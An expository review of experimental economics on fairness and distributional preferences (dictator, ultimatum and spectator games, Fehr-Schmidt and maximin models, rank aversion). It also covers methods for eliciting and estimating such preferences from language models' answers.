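# Measuring distributional preferences and fairness judgements in language models

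## What are distributional preferences, and what do experiments find in people?

Distributional preferences are preferences about who gets how much, beyond wanting more for oneself. Suppose someone receives 10 dollars and may give any part of it to a stranger. A person who cares only about their own payoff keeps all 10, but many people give some away. Some give 5, and others give 2 or 3. Experimental economists have studied what such choices reveal for four decades. Since 2023, researchers have given the same tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as people let these programs make more decisions for them.

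A person dividing 10 dollars with someone else can have several motives for giving away 5. The giver may dislike the gap between the two payoffs and be willing to give up money to shrink it, which economists call inequity aversion. Or the giver may want the worst-off person to get as much as possible (maximin). Both motives lead to an even split. A giver who only wants the largest total payoff (efficiency) has no reason to prefer any split, since the total is always 10 dollars. Some people also care about rank, for instance about not coming last. The basic games mostly measure these motives together, and separating them requires specially designed choices.

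### The games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum and the other must take what the dictator gives. The recipient cannot retaliate, so fear of rejection does not explain why dictators give. They could still have several motives. Collins, in the textbook chapter *Distribution*, distinguishes concern for the other person from the "warm glow" of having done good, and a dictator may also want to look decent. Appearances seem to matter a good deal, since giving falls by about half under double-blind procedures, which prevent even the experimenter from knowing who gave what. In a 2006 experiment, Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy raised the average gift from 18 to 27 percent of the sum by revealing family names. The game does not measure envy in dictators who keep at least half, because they never end up with less than the other player.

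In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, and each knows this of the other, the responder accepts any positive amount and the proposer offers next to nothing. People rarely play this way. Still, an offer of 4 dollars out of 10 is poor evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer may also offer 4 if they expect the responder to reject 2. Rejections are better evidence that people care about more than their own money, because no purely selfish responder would give up 2 dollars to deny the proposer 8 in a game played only once. But a rejection doesn't show whether the responder objects to the unequal split or to the proposer's unkindness in choosing it.

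A spectator divides money or goods among other people and has no stake in the result. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, put language models in this role and asked them for the fairest allocation of goods that the recipients valued differently. When valuations differ, a division can be fair by one standard and unfair by another. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own, and equitable if the values people place on their own shares are as equal as possible. In one of their examples, two people each receive a good they value at 35, which is perfectly equitable, but the first person values the second person's good at 45, so the division is not envy-free. Spectator choices show what someone thinks a good division is when self-interest plays no part, but not how much money they would give up to get it, because a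 spectator gives up nothing.

### The formulas

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, proposed what became the most cited formula in the field. It assigns each player a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the player likes better. For player i among n players with payoffs x₁ to xₙ:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n−1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n−1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

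Both sums run over all the other players j. The first term is the player's own money. The second adds up how far the player is behind each player who has more, weighted by α, the envy coefficient. The third adds up how far the player is ahead of each player who has less, weighted by β, the guilt coefficient. Dividing by n−1 keeps the weight of inequality from growing with the size of the group.

Suppose 10 dollars are split 7:3 and one of the players has α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If this person gets the 7, they are 4 dollars ahead and their utility is 7 − 0.25 × 4 = 6. If they get the 3, their utility is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. An even split gives either player a utility of 5. This person therefore prefers 7:3 to 5:5 when they get the 7, because guilt lowers their utility by 1, while splitting evenly would mean giving up 2 dollars. With β = 0.6, the utility of getting the 7 drops to 4.6, and they would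 rather split evenly. With α = 1, the utility of getting the 3 drops to −1, so as a responder they reject the offer, which gives them a utility of 0.

The same arithmetic gives two thresholds that help in interpreting almost any result expressed in α and β. A dictator who gives away a dollar loses one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the dictator splits the sum evenly if β exceeds 0.5 and keeps everything if β is lower. A responder accepts a share s of the sum only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter for α = 0.5 and a third for α = 1. This minimum share rises with α but never reaches half.

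Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β). They also required β to be below 1, since a person with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead, and they ruled out negative β, although they believed that some people enjoy being ahead. They set no upper limit on α, and thought that some people have values as high as 4, at which a person gives up one dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by 1.25 dollars. Without these restrictions, α and β can describe other motives. For example, a negative α with a positive β describes someone who welcomes gains to the other player whether behind or ahead.

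Describing a spectator's taste for equality requires a different formula, because Fehr and Schmidt's players compare themselves with others and do not care about inequality among those others. If a spectator receives nothing while two strangers share 10 dollars, both strangers are ahead of the spectator, and the envy term depends only on their combined 10 dollars. The formula therefore ranks a 9:1 split and a 5:5 split equally.

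In 2000 Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a model in which a person's utility depends on their own money and their fraction of the total, not on each other person's payoff. For a given amount of money, utility is highest at an equal share. Someone who gets 5 dollars out of 15 is equally content whether the other two people get 5 each or one gets 10 and the other nothing. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, that person has lower utility in the second case.

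Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, disputed in 2002 that gaps are what people mainly care about. Their participants gave up money to raise everyone's payoffs, low ones above all, more readily than they gave it up to reduce differences. The corresponding formula mixes own payoff, the lowest payoff and the total:

Vᵢ = (1 − λ) · xᵢ + λ · [δ · min(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1 − δ) · (x₁ + … + xₙ)]

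Here λ is the weight a person puts on everyone's welfare rather than their own payoff, and δ divides that weight between the worst-off person's payoff and the total. The social part is pure maximin when δ = 1 and pure efficiency when δ = 0. For the 7:3 split with both parameters at 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5, so the person with 7 has a utility of 6.75 and the person with 3 has 4.75. An even split gives each person a utility of 6.25. No term in this formula can be negative, so a responder with these preferences never rejects a positive offer. Charness and Rabin explained rejections separately, through reciprocity, in which people stop making sacrifices for those who are unwilling to make any and sometimes punish them.

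Collins sets out a simpler version for two players. A person who is ahead has utility ρxⱼ + (1 − ρ)xᵢ, and a person who is behind has utility σxⱼ + (1 − σ)xᵢ, so ρ and σ are the weights on the other player's payoff in the two positions. A person with ρ = 1 and σ = 0 cares only about the lower payoff, and a person with ρ = σ = 1/2 cares only about the total. Rearranging gives the two-player Fehr-Schmidt formula with β = ρ and α = −σ. The sign difference can mislead readers who compare coefficients across papers, because an envious person has a positive α but a negative σ.

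### What people do

Offers in the ultimatum game are the best-documented benchmark. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40 percent of the sum on average and responders reject 16 percent of offers. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, virtually nobody offered more than half, the vast majority offered between 40 and 50 percent, and almost nobody offered less than 20 percent. The same patterns held in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income to the participants, though across the whole literature Oosterbeek and colleagues found somewhat lower offers, and fewer rejections, when the sum was larger.

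Dictators give less than proposers offer in the ultimatum game. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, which drew on more than a hundred published experiments, put the average gift at about 28 percent of the sum. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found the results robust with one important exception. Engel had found no significant effect of also allowing dictators to take money from the recipient, as some experiments do, but Zhang and Ortmann found a substantial one. The average dictator gift is roughly 12 percentage points lower than the average ultimatum offer, which suggests how much of the offer is made to avoid rejection. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different experiments with different participants.

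The Fehr-Schmidt formula comes close to the average ultimatum offer in these figures but fits rejections and dictator gifts less well. Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of coefficients to match earlier ultimatum experiments. They set α at 0, 0.5 or 1 for 30 percent of people each and at 4 for the remaining 10 percent, and β at 0 for 30 percent, 0.25 for another 30 and 0.6 for 40. In such a population, a selfish proposer who does not know whom they face does best by offering a third, which nine responders in ten accept. Proposers with β = 0.25 do slightly better by offering four ninths, which nobody refuses, and those with β = 0.6 offer half. The average offer is 43 percent, close to the real 40, but this is expected because the coefficients were chosen to match such experiments. Responders in this calculation reject only 3 percent of offers. In the dictator game, the formula predicts that 40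 percent of people give half and everyone else gives nothing, for an average of 20 percent, with none of the gifts of 2 or 3 dollars that real dictators often make. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this last problem and suggested that for some people the dislike of being ahead is not linear in the size of the gap.

Later researchers estimated the coefficients directly from choices. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) collects 289 such estimates from 40 articles. The December 2022 version gives an average envy coefficient of 0.467 and an average guilt coefficient of 0.331, after giving more weight to precise estimates and allowing for several estimates from the same study. (A July draft gave 0.426 and 0.290, so citations may use either pair.) A responder with the average envy coefficient would reject offers below about 24 percent of the sum, which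 is consistent with how rarely proposers offer less than 20 percent.

The averages conceal a great deal, most of all the effect of the task.

| Estimates in Nunnari and Pozzi | Envy coefficient (α) | Guilt coefficient (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, with 95% interval | 0.467 (0.302 to 0.642) | 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396) |
| Simple mean, all estimates | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Simple mean, strategic games | 0.63 | 0.11 |
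| Simple mean, individual choices | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Strategic games are those in which another player's action also affects the outcome, such as the ultimatum game. Individual choices are dictator games and menus of fixed allocations. The estimate of α, which measures envy, is about five times as large in strategic games (0.63) as in individual choices (0.12), where the median estimate is slightly below zero. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α in a strategic game also reflects reciprocity, the urge to retaliate against an unkind proposer. This seems right, because a person choosing from a menu has nobody to retaliate against. There is therefore no single human value of α to compare a language model with. A coefficient estimated from menu choices should be compared with 0.12, and one estimated from rejected offers with 0.63.

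The assumption that envy outweighs guilt is also poorly supported. α was larger than β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, and the two coefficients were practically uncorrelated. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative. Correcting for possible publication bias reverses the order of the averages, to 0.340 for α and 0.400 for β, though both remain clearly positive. The evidence that people dislike being ahead of others, and will give up some of their own payoff to avoid it, is thus at least as strong as the evidence that they dislike being behind.

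Most of the participants were college students, so the results may not hold for the general population. A representative sample of that population contains inequality-averse, altruistic and selfish types, but among students only the altruistic and selfish types appear. Differences in age and education probably explain this. An average coefficient can also misdescribe individuals. Someone with a β of 0.331 would give nothing in a dictator game, but the average comes from a mixture of people who give nothing, people who give half and people in between.

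### What a language model is, and why it might sound fair

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text it receives (the prompt), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often. The same question can therefore produce an answer of 5 dollars on one run and 3 dollars on the next.

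For this reason researchers ask the same question many times and study the distribution of answers. Hosseini and Khanna posed each of their allocation problems 100 times to each model at a temperature of 1.0. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, drew 50 answers for every version of an ultimatum game and cleared the conversation before each one, so that no answer could influence the next. They also used a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the question, to make the models state the amounts to keep and to hand over in a fixed format. A hundred such answers are draws from one program, not responses from a hundred people, and their spread depends partly on the temperature setting.

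A model that has only learned to predict text can produce toxic or useless replies, so developers train it further, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare answers to the same prompt, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that program. Even if none of these comparisons involve dividing money, people may favor answers that sound considerate, and the model may then pick up a general habit of giving them. In a dictator or ultimatum game, the considerate-sounding answer is an even split or something more generous.

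Araujo and Uhlig think this training probably explains why some of their models, as proposers, gave away well over half of the sum, which human proposers almost never do. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing the same model before and after the training. The text that models learn from could also be part of the cause, since people wrote most of it. A model might also repeat the published results of these games, although Araujo and Uhlig saw little sign of that in the reasons their models gave.

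The human studies in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection all paid participants in money. A language model that "keeps" 7 dollars gets nothing, and the recipient usually does not exist. An envy coefficient of 0.5 for a model therefore summarises its answers about hypothetical payoffs, whereas for a person it summarises choices that cost them money.

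## Which choices tell equality, the worst-off, the total and rank apart?

When two people share a fixed sum, no choice between splits can separate a dislike of gaps from a concern for the worst-off. The gap equals the total minus twice the smaller payoff, so raising the smaller payoff always narrows the gap. With 10 dollars to divide, for example, a 7:3 split is better than 8:2 by both standards. Concern for rank is also hard to isolate, because with two people, coming last just means having less than the other.

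Rejections in the ultimatum game are slightly better evidence of a preference for equality, since neither maximin nor efficiency can explain them, but they may be retaliation instead.

Adding a third person helps separate equality from concern for the worst-off, even when the total is fixed. For example, (8, 8, 2) and (11, 4, 3) both add up to 18. The largest gap between two people is smaller in (8, 8, 2), at 6 rather than 8, but the poorest person gets more in (11, 4, 3).

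### A menu with four different answers

Suppose A, B and C have 10, 6 and 2 dollars, and a spectator must replace these holdings with one of four distributions.

| Payoffs of A, B and C | Total | Lowest payoff | Largest gap | Original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 6, 2) | 24 | 2 | 14 | kept |
| (5, 10, 6) | 21 | 5 | 5 | changed |
| (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 4 | 0 | erased |
| (8, 6, 3) | 17 | 3 | 5 | kept |

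A spectator who cares only about the total picks (16, 6, 2). One who cares only about the worst-off (maximin) picks (5, 10, 6), and one who cares only about equality picks (4, 4, 4), even though everyone would be better off under (5, 10, 6). A spectator who wants to help the poorest while keeping everyone's original rank picks (8, 6, 3).

The comparison between (5, 10, 6) and (8, 6, 3) is the most informative about rank. The gaps between the three pairs of people add up to 10 dollars in both, while (5, 10, 6) has the higher total and the higher minimum. Concern for equality, the worst-off or the total therefore gives no reason to choose (8, 6, 3). A model might still choose it out of reluctance to take people's money, because A loses 2 dollars under (8, 6, 3) and 5 under (5, 10, 6).

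The menu has two other weaknesses. First, some people may object to C overtaking A but not to a tie. If they also want the highest possible minimum, they will pick (4, 4, 4) and look like egalitarians. Lowering that option to (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) solves this, but then choosing equality means giving up much more money. Second, people may have mixed motives, which is harder to fix. Take a spectator who values the total but subtracts half a point for every dollar in the three pairwise gaps. In the order of the table, the options score 10, 16, 12 and 12, so this spectator picks (5, 10, 6) without giving the worst-off any special weight. One menu can identify people with a single motive, but identifying mixed motives requires several menus with different numbers.

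### Equality or the worst-off?

Engelmann and Strobel built such a set of menus in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004). They began with an example in which different motives lead to the same choice. Person 2 chooses between (9, 8, 4) and (8, 8, 8), and picks (8, 8, 8) whether they care about gaps, the total or the poorest. If (11, 10, 9) is also available, selfishness, efficiency and maximin all favor it, and only a dislike of gaps still favors (8, 8, 8). Choosing (8, 8, 8) from this larger menu is therefore good evidence of inequity aversion. Choosing (11, 10, 9) is very weak evidence against it, because under the Fehr-Schmidt formula person 2 gives up the 2 extra units only if α and β add up to more than 4, which would not be true even of most inequity-averse people.

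In introductory economics lectures at Humboldt University in Berlin, 586 students took part in 13 versions of the experiment. Each student chose one of three distributions as if they were person 2. They were then randomly sorted into groups of three and assigned roles, and person 2's choice determined what the group earned. In most versions person 2 received the same amount under every option, so selfishness could not affect the choice. Four of the menus, each given to 30 students, show the pattern. Payoffs are in German marks, with the chooser's in the middle.

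| Menu | Highest total | In between | Lowest total | Fehr-Schmidt prediction | Maximin prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy game | (16, 8, 5): 70% | (13, 8, 3): 27% | (10, 8, 1): 3% | lowest total | highest total |
| Rich game | (11, 12, 2): 27% | (8, 12, 3): 20% | (5, 12, 4): 53% | highest total | lowest total |
| Poor game | (14, 4, 5): 60% | (11, 4, 6): 7% | (8, 4, 7): 33% | lowest total | none |
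| Tax game | (21, 9, 3): 40% | (17, 9, 4): 23% | (13, 9, 5): 37% | lowest total | lowest total |

The envy game is evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that a person's envy coefficient (α) is at least as large as their guilt coefficient (β), more than against inequity aversion as such. Moving from (16, 8, 5) to (10, 8, 1) brings the richest person 6 marks closer to the chooser and pushes the poorest 4 marks further away. If α ≥ β, this move is an improvement under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, which therefore predicts (10, 8, 1), a choice only one student made. Engelmann and Strobel acknowledged that the formula does much better without this assumption. With the mean coefficients that Nunnari and Pozzi report for individual choices, 0.12 for envy and 0.31 for guilt, it favors (16, 8, 5), which 70 percent chose.

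In the rich game, most students chose (5, 12, 4), which raised the poorest person's payoff from 2 marks to 4 at a cost of 6 marks to person 1. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot explain this choice, because it counts only the gaps between the chooser and the others, which grow from 11 marks to 15 in total. But the gap between the other two people shrinks from 9 marks to 1, so someone who dislikes inequality anywhere in the group would also choose (5, 12, 4). Such a person would pick the option with the lowest total in all four menus. In the rich game, where that option doubled the lowest payoff, 53 percent of students chose it, but only 3 percent did in the envy game, where it cut the lowest payoff from 5 marks to 1. This contrast is the best evidence in the table that students cared about the worst-off and not just about gaps. It rests on 30 people per menu, and within the rich game the difference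 between 53 and 27 percent could easily be chance.

The total mattered too. In two further tax games with 68 students each, 84 percent chose the best option for the poorest person when it also had the highest total, but only 37 percent did when it had the lowest. Some students also gave up money to get the split they preferred. In a version of the envy game, 77 percent chose (16, 7, 5) over (10, 9, 1), even though it left them with 2 marks less.

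Engelmann and Strobel then pooled the choices and fitted a random-utility model, in which people are more likely to choose options with higher utility. An extra mark for the poorest person multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 1.49, and an extra mark in the total multiplied them by 1.23. Neither of the Fehr-Schmidt terms had a significant effect. But when the researchers removed the lowest payoff from the model, a dislike of gaps became highly significant. In an analysis with no term for the worst-off, choices that people may have made to help the poorest will therefore look like a preference for equality.

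Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, raised two objections, one of them statistical. The chooser's own payoff and the total together determine the difference between how far the chooser is behind others (the envy term) and how far ahead (the guilt term), so a regression cannot include all four quantities. Dropping the guilt term makes the total insignificant, and dropping the total makes the envy term highly significant. The regression therefore can't show whether people care more about the total or about gaps. The result for maximin is safer because the lowest payoff is not one of the four quantities.

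The other objection concerned the subjects, who were students of economics and business administration. They had chosen a field that prizes efficiency, and they learn early that efficiency is desirable. Fehr and colleagues repeated the tax game and the poor game with economics students and other people in Munich and Zurich. Here "most equal" means the option with the lowest total.

| Participants | Tax game: highest total | Tax game: most equal | Poor game: highest total | Poor game: most equal |
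|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Munich (109) | 66% | 23% | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich (83) | 27% | 58% | 25% | 54% |
| Economics students, Zurich (58) | 53% | 31% | 53% | 31% |
| Non-economists, Zurich (162) | 38% | 48% | 33% | 52% |

Across all their data, economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal option. The Zurich non-economists included 62 bank employees without a college education, who chose much like the law and medicine students. Women chose the most equal option about 10 points more often than men, while political attitudes made almost no difference. Economics students who had just played an ultimatum game chose the highest total less often, by 25 points in the tax game and 15 in the poor game. Fehr and colleagues suspected that the ultimatum game had made them see the other participants as opponents.

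The reply shows convincingly that economics students are an unreliable guide to how much other people care about the total. It is weaker evidence on whether other people care about gaps or about the poor. In the tax game, equality and maximin recommend the same option. Fehr and colleagues regarded the poor game as a clean test of inequity aversion, because the chooser always has the lowest payoff and cannot change it. But a chooser who disregards their own payoff and wants to help the poorer of the other two also picks (8, 4, 7), which gives that person 7 marks instead of 5. The reply did not include the envy and rich games, where the two motives are easier to tell apart.

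### Choosing for a group

Further evidence for maximin comes from spectators who chose for others and were not recruited in economics lectures. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked roughly 170 online participants in the United States to imagine managing a hotel and pick one drink to serve to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one menu, the drinks were worth (3, 4), (5, 8), (4, 11) and (2, 12), with the less happy guest's enjoyment first. Of these, (3, 4) is the most equal, (5, 8) is the best for the less happy guest and so the maximin choice, (4, 11) has the highest total, and (2, 12) makes one guest as happy as possible.

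Each participant saw 20 menus. In four of them, as in this example, each drink was best by a different measure. Four others held the total constant across drinks. With only two guests, choices from these menus cannot distinguish equality from maximin. Another four held the lowest enjoyment constant, so a more equal drink had a lower total. The remaining eight were random.

Gates and colleagues compared participants' choices with simulated random ones. In the basic version, the participants' choices scored 19.7 standard errors above chance on maximin, 11.2 on the total and 10.9 on equality. Maximin also came first when the manager was a robot and when the guests were friends or strangers. When participants learned that they were one of the two guests, but not which one, the total came slightly ahead of maximin, and equality did no better than chance. Engelmann and Strobel's students were also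 uncertain about their role. When the researchers told other students their role in advance, choices of the highest total fell by a sixth, though this difference was not significant. People may favour the total somewhat more when they don't know their own position.

The researchers also estimated a weight for each measure. When they treated everyone's choices as one person's, maximin received all the weight in the four versions where participants were not guests themselves. This overstates maximin's importance, because the total also predicted choices well. The weights had to add up to one, which in this model means that the odds of choosing one drink over another can never exceed about 2.7 to 1. A model with that limit tends to put all the weight on the one measure that best separates chosen from rejected drinks. In later experiments, participants served several drinks in a row, and maximin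 applied to the whole sequence again described their choices best.

### Rank

Some welfare formulas use rank to weight payoffs, which is separate from anyone's wish to keep their place. They sort the payoffs and give the lowest the largest weight. Equal weights would give the average payoff, and putting all the weight on the lowest payoff would give maximin. For three people, one common choice is 5/9 for the lowest payoff, 3/9 for the middle one and 1/9 for the highest. The weighted sum then equals the average payoff multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same payoff.

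For (5, 10, 6), the sorted payoffs are 5, 6 and 10, so welfare is (5 × 5 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 10)/9 = 5.9. The same calculation gives 4.9 for (16, 6, 2), 4.6 for (8, 6, 3) and 4.0 for (4, 4, 4). The option (5, 10, 6) therefore scores highest, although it moves A from first place to last. The option (10, 6, 5), which leaves everyone in their original place, would get the same score because the formula doesn't account for who holds which position, and this matters to a person with a rank-based preference.

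*Last-Place Aversion* (Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues, 2013) proposes that people care about rank mainly at the bottom. Its utility formula includes a fixed bonus for everyone except the person in last place. In their first test, the researchers randomly gave the six players in each group different amounts, from $1.75 to $3.00 in 25-cent steps. Each player could take 13 cents for certain or a gamble with a 75 percent chance of winning 50 cents and a 25 percent chance of losing a dollar. Players in last place, who could escape it only by gambling, chose the gamble about 13 percentage points more often than players in the other five ranks, who all chose it at about the same rate.

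Their second experiment comes closer to measuring a distributional preference. Six players received 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 dollars at random, and each had to give an extra 2 dollars, which they could not keep, to the person just above or just below them. Giving to the person below meant falling behind them. If the player with 2 dollars gives to the person below, the payoffs become (3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) and this player is last. If they give to the person above, the payoffs become (1, 2, 5, 4, 5, 6). The total is the same either way. Maximin favors giving to the person below most strongly for this player, because no one else can raise the lowest payoff.

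The Fehr-Schmidt formula also favors giving down, by (α + β)/5 dollars for every player with a neighbor on both sides. With the coefficients for individual choices, 0.12 for envy and 0.31 for guilt, the advantage is only about 9 cents, so even a mild aversion to last place could outweigh it. The advantage is the same at each of these ranks, so it cannot explain why players near the bottom gave down less often. Players gave down 75 percent of the time overall and over 80 percent in the top half, but less than 60 percent in second-to-last place.

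A version with eight players helped rule out the explanation that people just want to be above the middle. The player just below the middle gave to the lower-ranked player about as often as those higher up did, while the second-to-last player again did so least often. Compared with players at other ranks who faced the same choice, the second-to-last player gave to the lower-ranked player 12 percentage points less often in groups of six and 7 points less often in groups of eight. Both estimates were significant only at the 10 percent level, though the result for groups of eight was stronger when the first two rounds were left out.

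Last-place aversion then failed to replicate twice. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 experiments with samples large enough to give at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the original effect. Eleven succeeded. FORRT's *Last-Place Aversion* lists the last-place aversion experiment among the failures, meaning that the replication found no significant effect in the original direction. The project tested one result per paper, in this case drawn at random from several equally central ones, so the failure does not cover everything in the original. *Last word not yet spoken* (Martinangeli and Windsteiger, 2020) also found no last-place aversion when it repeated the original design, but did find it after changing the design so that players kept their ranks from round to round.

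This last result makes some sense, since people may not care much about a rank that a computer reshuffles every few minutes. It also fits a variant of the original gambling experiment in which balances carried over between rounds and the players in the bottom two places both gambled more. But the result is positive only after a failed replication and a change of design, so it needs to be replicated itself. For now, last-place aversion is a plausible hypothesis about people that is too uncertain to serve as a benchmark for language models.

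The evidence that people dislike rank reversals among others looks somewhat better. In *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2017) let spectators accept or reject transfers that changed other people's incomes. According to Quartz's *Humans want equality, researchers found*, the transfers went from a richer person to a poorer one, and participants from India, the United States and China played the game first. Adults were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it reversed the ranking. Nomadic Tibetan herders, who have little contact with markets, showed an exceptionally strong aversion to reversals. In children, the aversion appeared between the ages of six and seven, about two years after a dislike of inequality. Martinangeli and Windsteiger also found a general dislike of rank reversals, again in their design with fixed ranks.

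Experiments of this kind are confounded, because a transfer that reverses who is richer always differs in some other way from one that preserves the order. Suppose one person has 10 dollars and another has 6. Moving 1 dollar to the poorer person gives (9, 7), and moving 3 gives (7, 9). The total, the lower payoff and the gap are the same in both outcomes, but the richer person loses three times as much in the second. If both transfers are 3 dollars, the gap shrinks by different amounts: by 6 dollars when (12, 4) becomes (9, 7), but by only 2 when (10, 6) becomes (7, 9). People may therefore reject the reversal because it takes more money from someone, or because it narrows the gap less for the same transfer.

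### How to test language models for rank

No published study seems to have tested language models for last-place aversion or rank-reversal aversion. The closest tests are the allocation problems that Hosseini and Khanna gave to models, which separate three motives: equality, helping the worst-off and maximizing the total. In one example, the possible payoffs to two people include (35, 35), which is equal, (45, 65), which is best for the worse-off person, and (80, 40), which has the highest total. But nobody owns anything at the start, so there is no original ranking for a model to preserve.

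The menu with A, B and C would be a reasonable first test. If a model chose (8, 6, 3) over (5, 10, 6), concern for the total, the minimum or the gaps could not explain the choice. But the model might be reluctant to take money from A, so a better test would leave A's money alone. If A has 10 dollars and B has 6, a spectator could use outside funds to raise B's payoff to either 9.90 or 10.10. Both options leave the same gap, but 10.10 is slightly better for the total and for the worse-off person. Nobody loses money under either option, and the two bonuses are nearly the same size. A model that repeatedly prefers 9.90 to 10.10 would therefore show a dislike of B overtaking A.

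Testing many amounts between 8 and 12 would make this more convincing. The appeal of a higher total, a higher minimum or a smaller gap changes gradually across this range, but an aversion to rank reversals should make the model's approval drop abruptly just above 10. Repeating the test with starting amounts such as 10.37 and 6.12 would show whether the model is only reacting to a round number.

A language model may also repeat the order in which the prompt listed the amounts, which would look like respect for rank. The experimenter should therefore shuffle the names and sometimes list the poorer person first. A control version without the starting amounts, in which the model only chooses the better payoffs, would show whether the original order affects its choices at all. The prompt should also explain how the order arose. *Rank reversal aversion and fairness in hierarchies* proposes that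 people's dislike of reversals depends on whether the hierarchy is fair, and without this explanation a model may treat A's amount as earned.

The 2-dollar giving game would work as a test of last-place aversion with little change. The experimenter would tell the model its rank and vary that rank between conversations. A model that usually gives to the person below, but does so less often when it is second to last, would match the pattern Kuziemko and colleagues reported in people. The test needs to compare ranks because a general habit of helping the poorer neighbor would affect the answers at every rank.

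## How are a model's answers turned into preference parameters?

A test of any motive produces a list of amounts or choices, from which researchers estimate a coefficient. They write a prompt, give the model a role, fix the answer format, repeat the question, discard invalid answers and fit a formula to the rest. Each step can change the coefficient, and the fitting step can change it even when the answers stay the same.

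### Collecting the answers

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) print their prompts in full in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, so the effect of the wording is easy to see. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 that anyone can download, including Phi 4, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4. In their dictator game, the model offers the recipient a proportion of a pot. If the recipient accepts, both get their shares. If the recipient rejects the offer, the model keeps everything. In the standard game, the recipient has no choice. The added choice should not matter to a player who understands it, because a rejection only makes that player richer.

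Some models do not seem to have understood that the recipient cannot reject the offer. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of that size, which is a reason to be generous in an ultimatum game but not in this one. A guilt coefficient (β) estimated from such answers would partly reflect attempts to avoid a rejection that cannot happen. As a check, Cook and colleagues also ran a "pie game", in which the recipient chooses which of the two shares to take, so even a selfish player should split evenly. Nearly all the models did. This is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that always splits evenly would also pass.

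The role the prompt gives the model matters too. In one version, the model divides money with "me", so the recipient is the user, whom the model was trained to please. In another, the model is Player A and divides the pot with Player B. In a third, it advises Player A, who is described as wanting as many points as possible. The versions that make the model a player don't include a goal, so if it recommends a smaller gift as an adviser, the reason may be the stated goal rather than the role. A spectator prompt would remove the model's stake, but the answers could not be used to estimate the envy coefficient (α) or β, which weight differences between the chooser's own payoff and other people's.

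Researchers then choose the form of the answer. Cook and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed data format, sometimes with a written rationale. Others offer either a menu of answers or a price list, which is a series of two-option choices where one amount rises from row to row. The row where the model switches shows roughly where it is indifferent. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, compared free answers with menus of 21 amounts for four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Across five decisions in four games, the menu significantly changed 11 of the 20 average answers, so coefficients from the two formats are not directly comparable. The researchers recommend free answers where the task allows them.

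When a single question is repeated, each repetition should start in a fresh conversation. For a task with many questions, researchers must either ask them one at a time, with earlier answers visible, or put them all in one prompt. Wang and colleagues tried both with 25 division decisions and scored the consistency of each set of choices, with 1 as perfect. Using a single prompt lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.968 to 0.756 and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.994 to 0.889, but did not lower the scores of the two larger models. All four models are now old, and newer small models may not have this problem.

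Some answers are unusable because the model refuses, ignores the format or hands out more than the pot. Wang and colleagues replaced such answers until they had enough valid ones, and advise reporting how many were unusable. Only four of the twelve published studies they reviewed reported this number. It matters if a model is more likely to refuse when it would make certain choices. Suppose a model would keep everything in 40 of 100 conversations but refuses to answer in half of those 40. Of the 80 valid answers, 20 are selfish, so the selfish share appears to be 25 percent instead of 40 percent.

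### What a hundred answers from one model measure

If 60 of 100 people give half and 40 give nothing, the group probably contains fair-minded people and selfish people, most of whom would do the same again. The same 100 answers from one model show that a single program gives half in about 60 percent of conversations. Collecting 10,000 answers would give a more precise estimate of that percentage for the same model, prompt and settings, but would not show what the model does when the prompt is worded differently.

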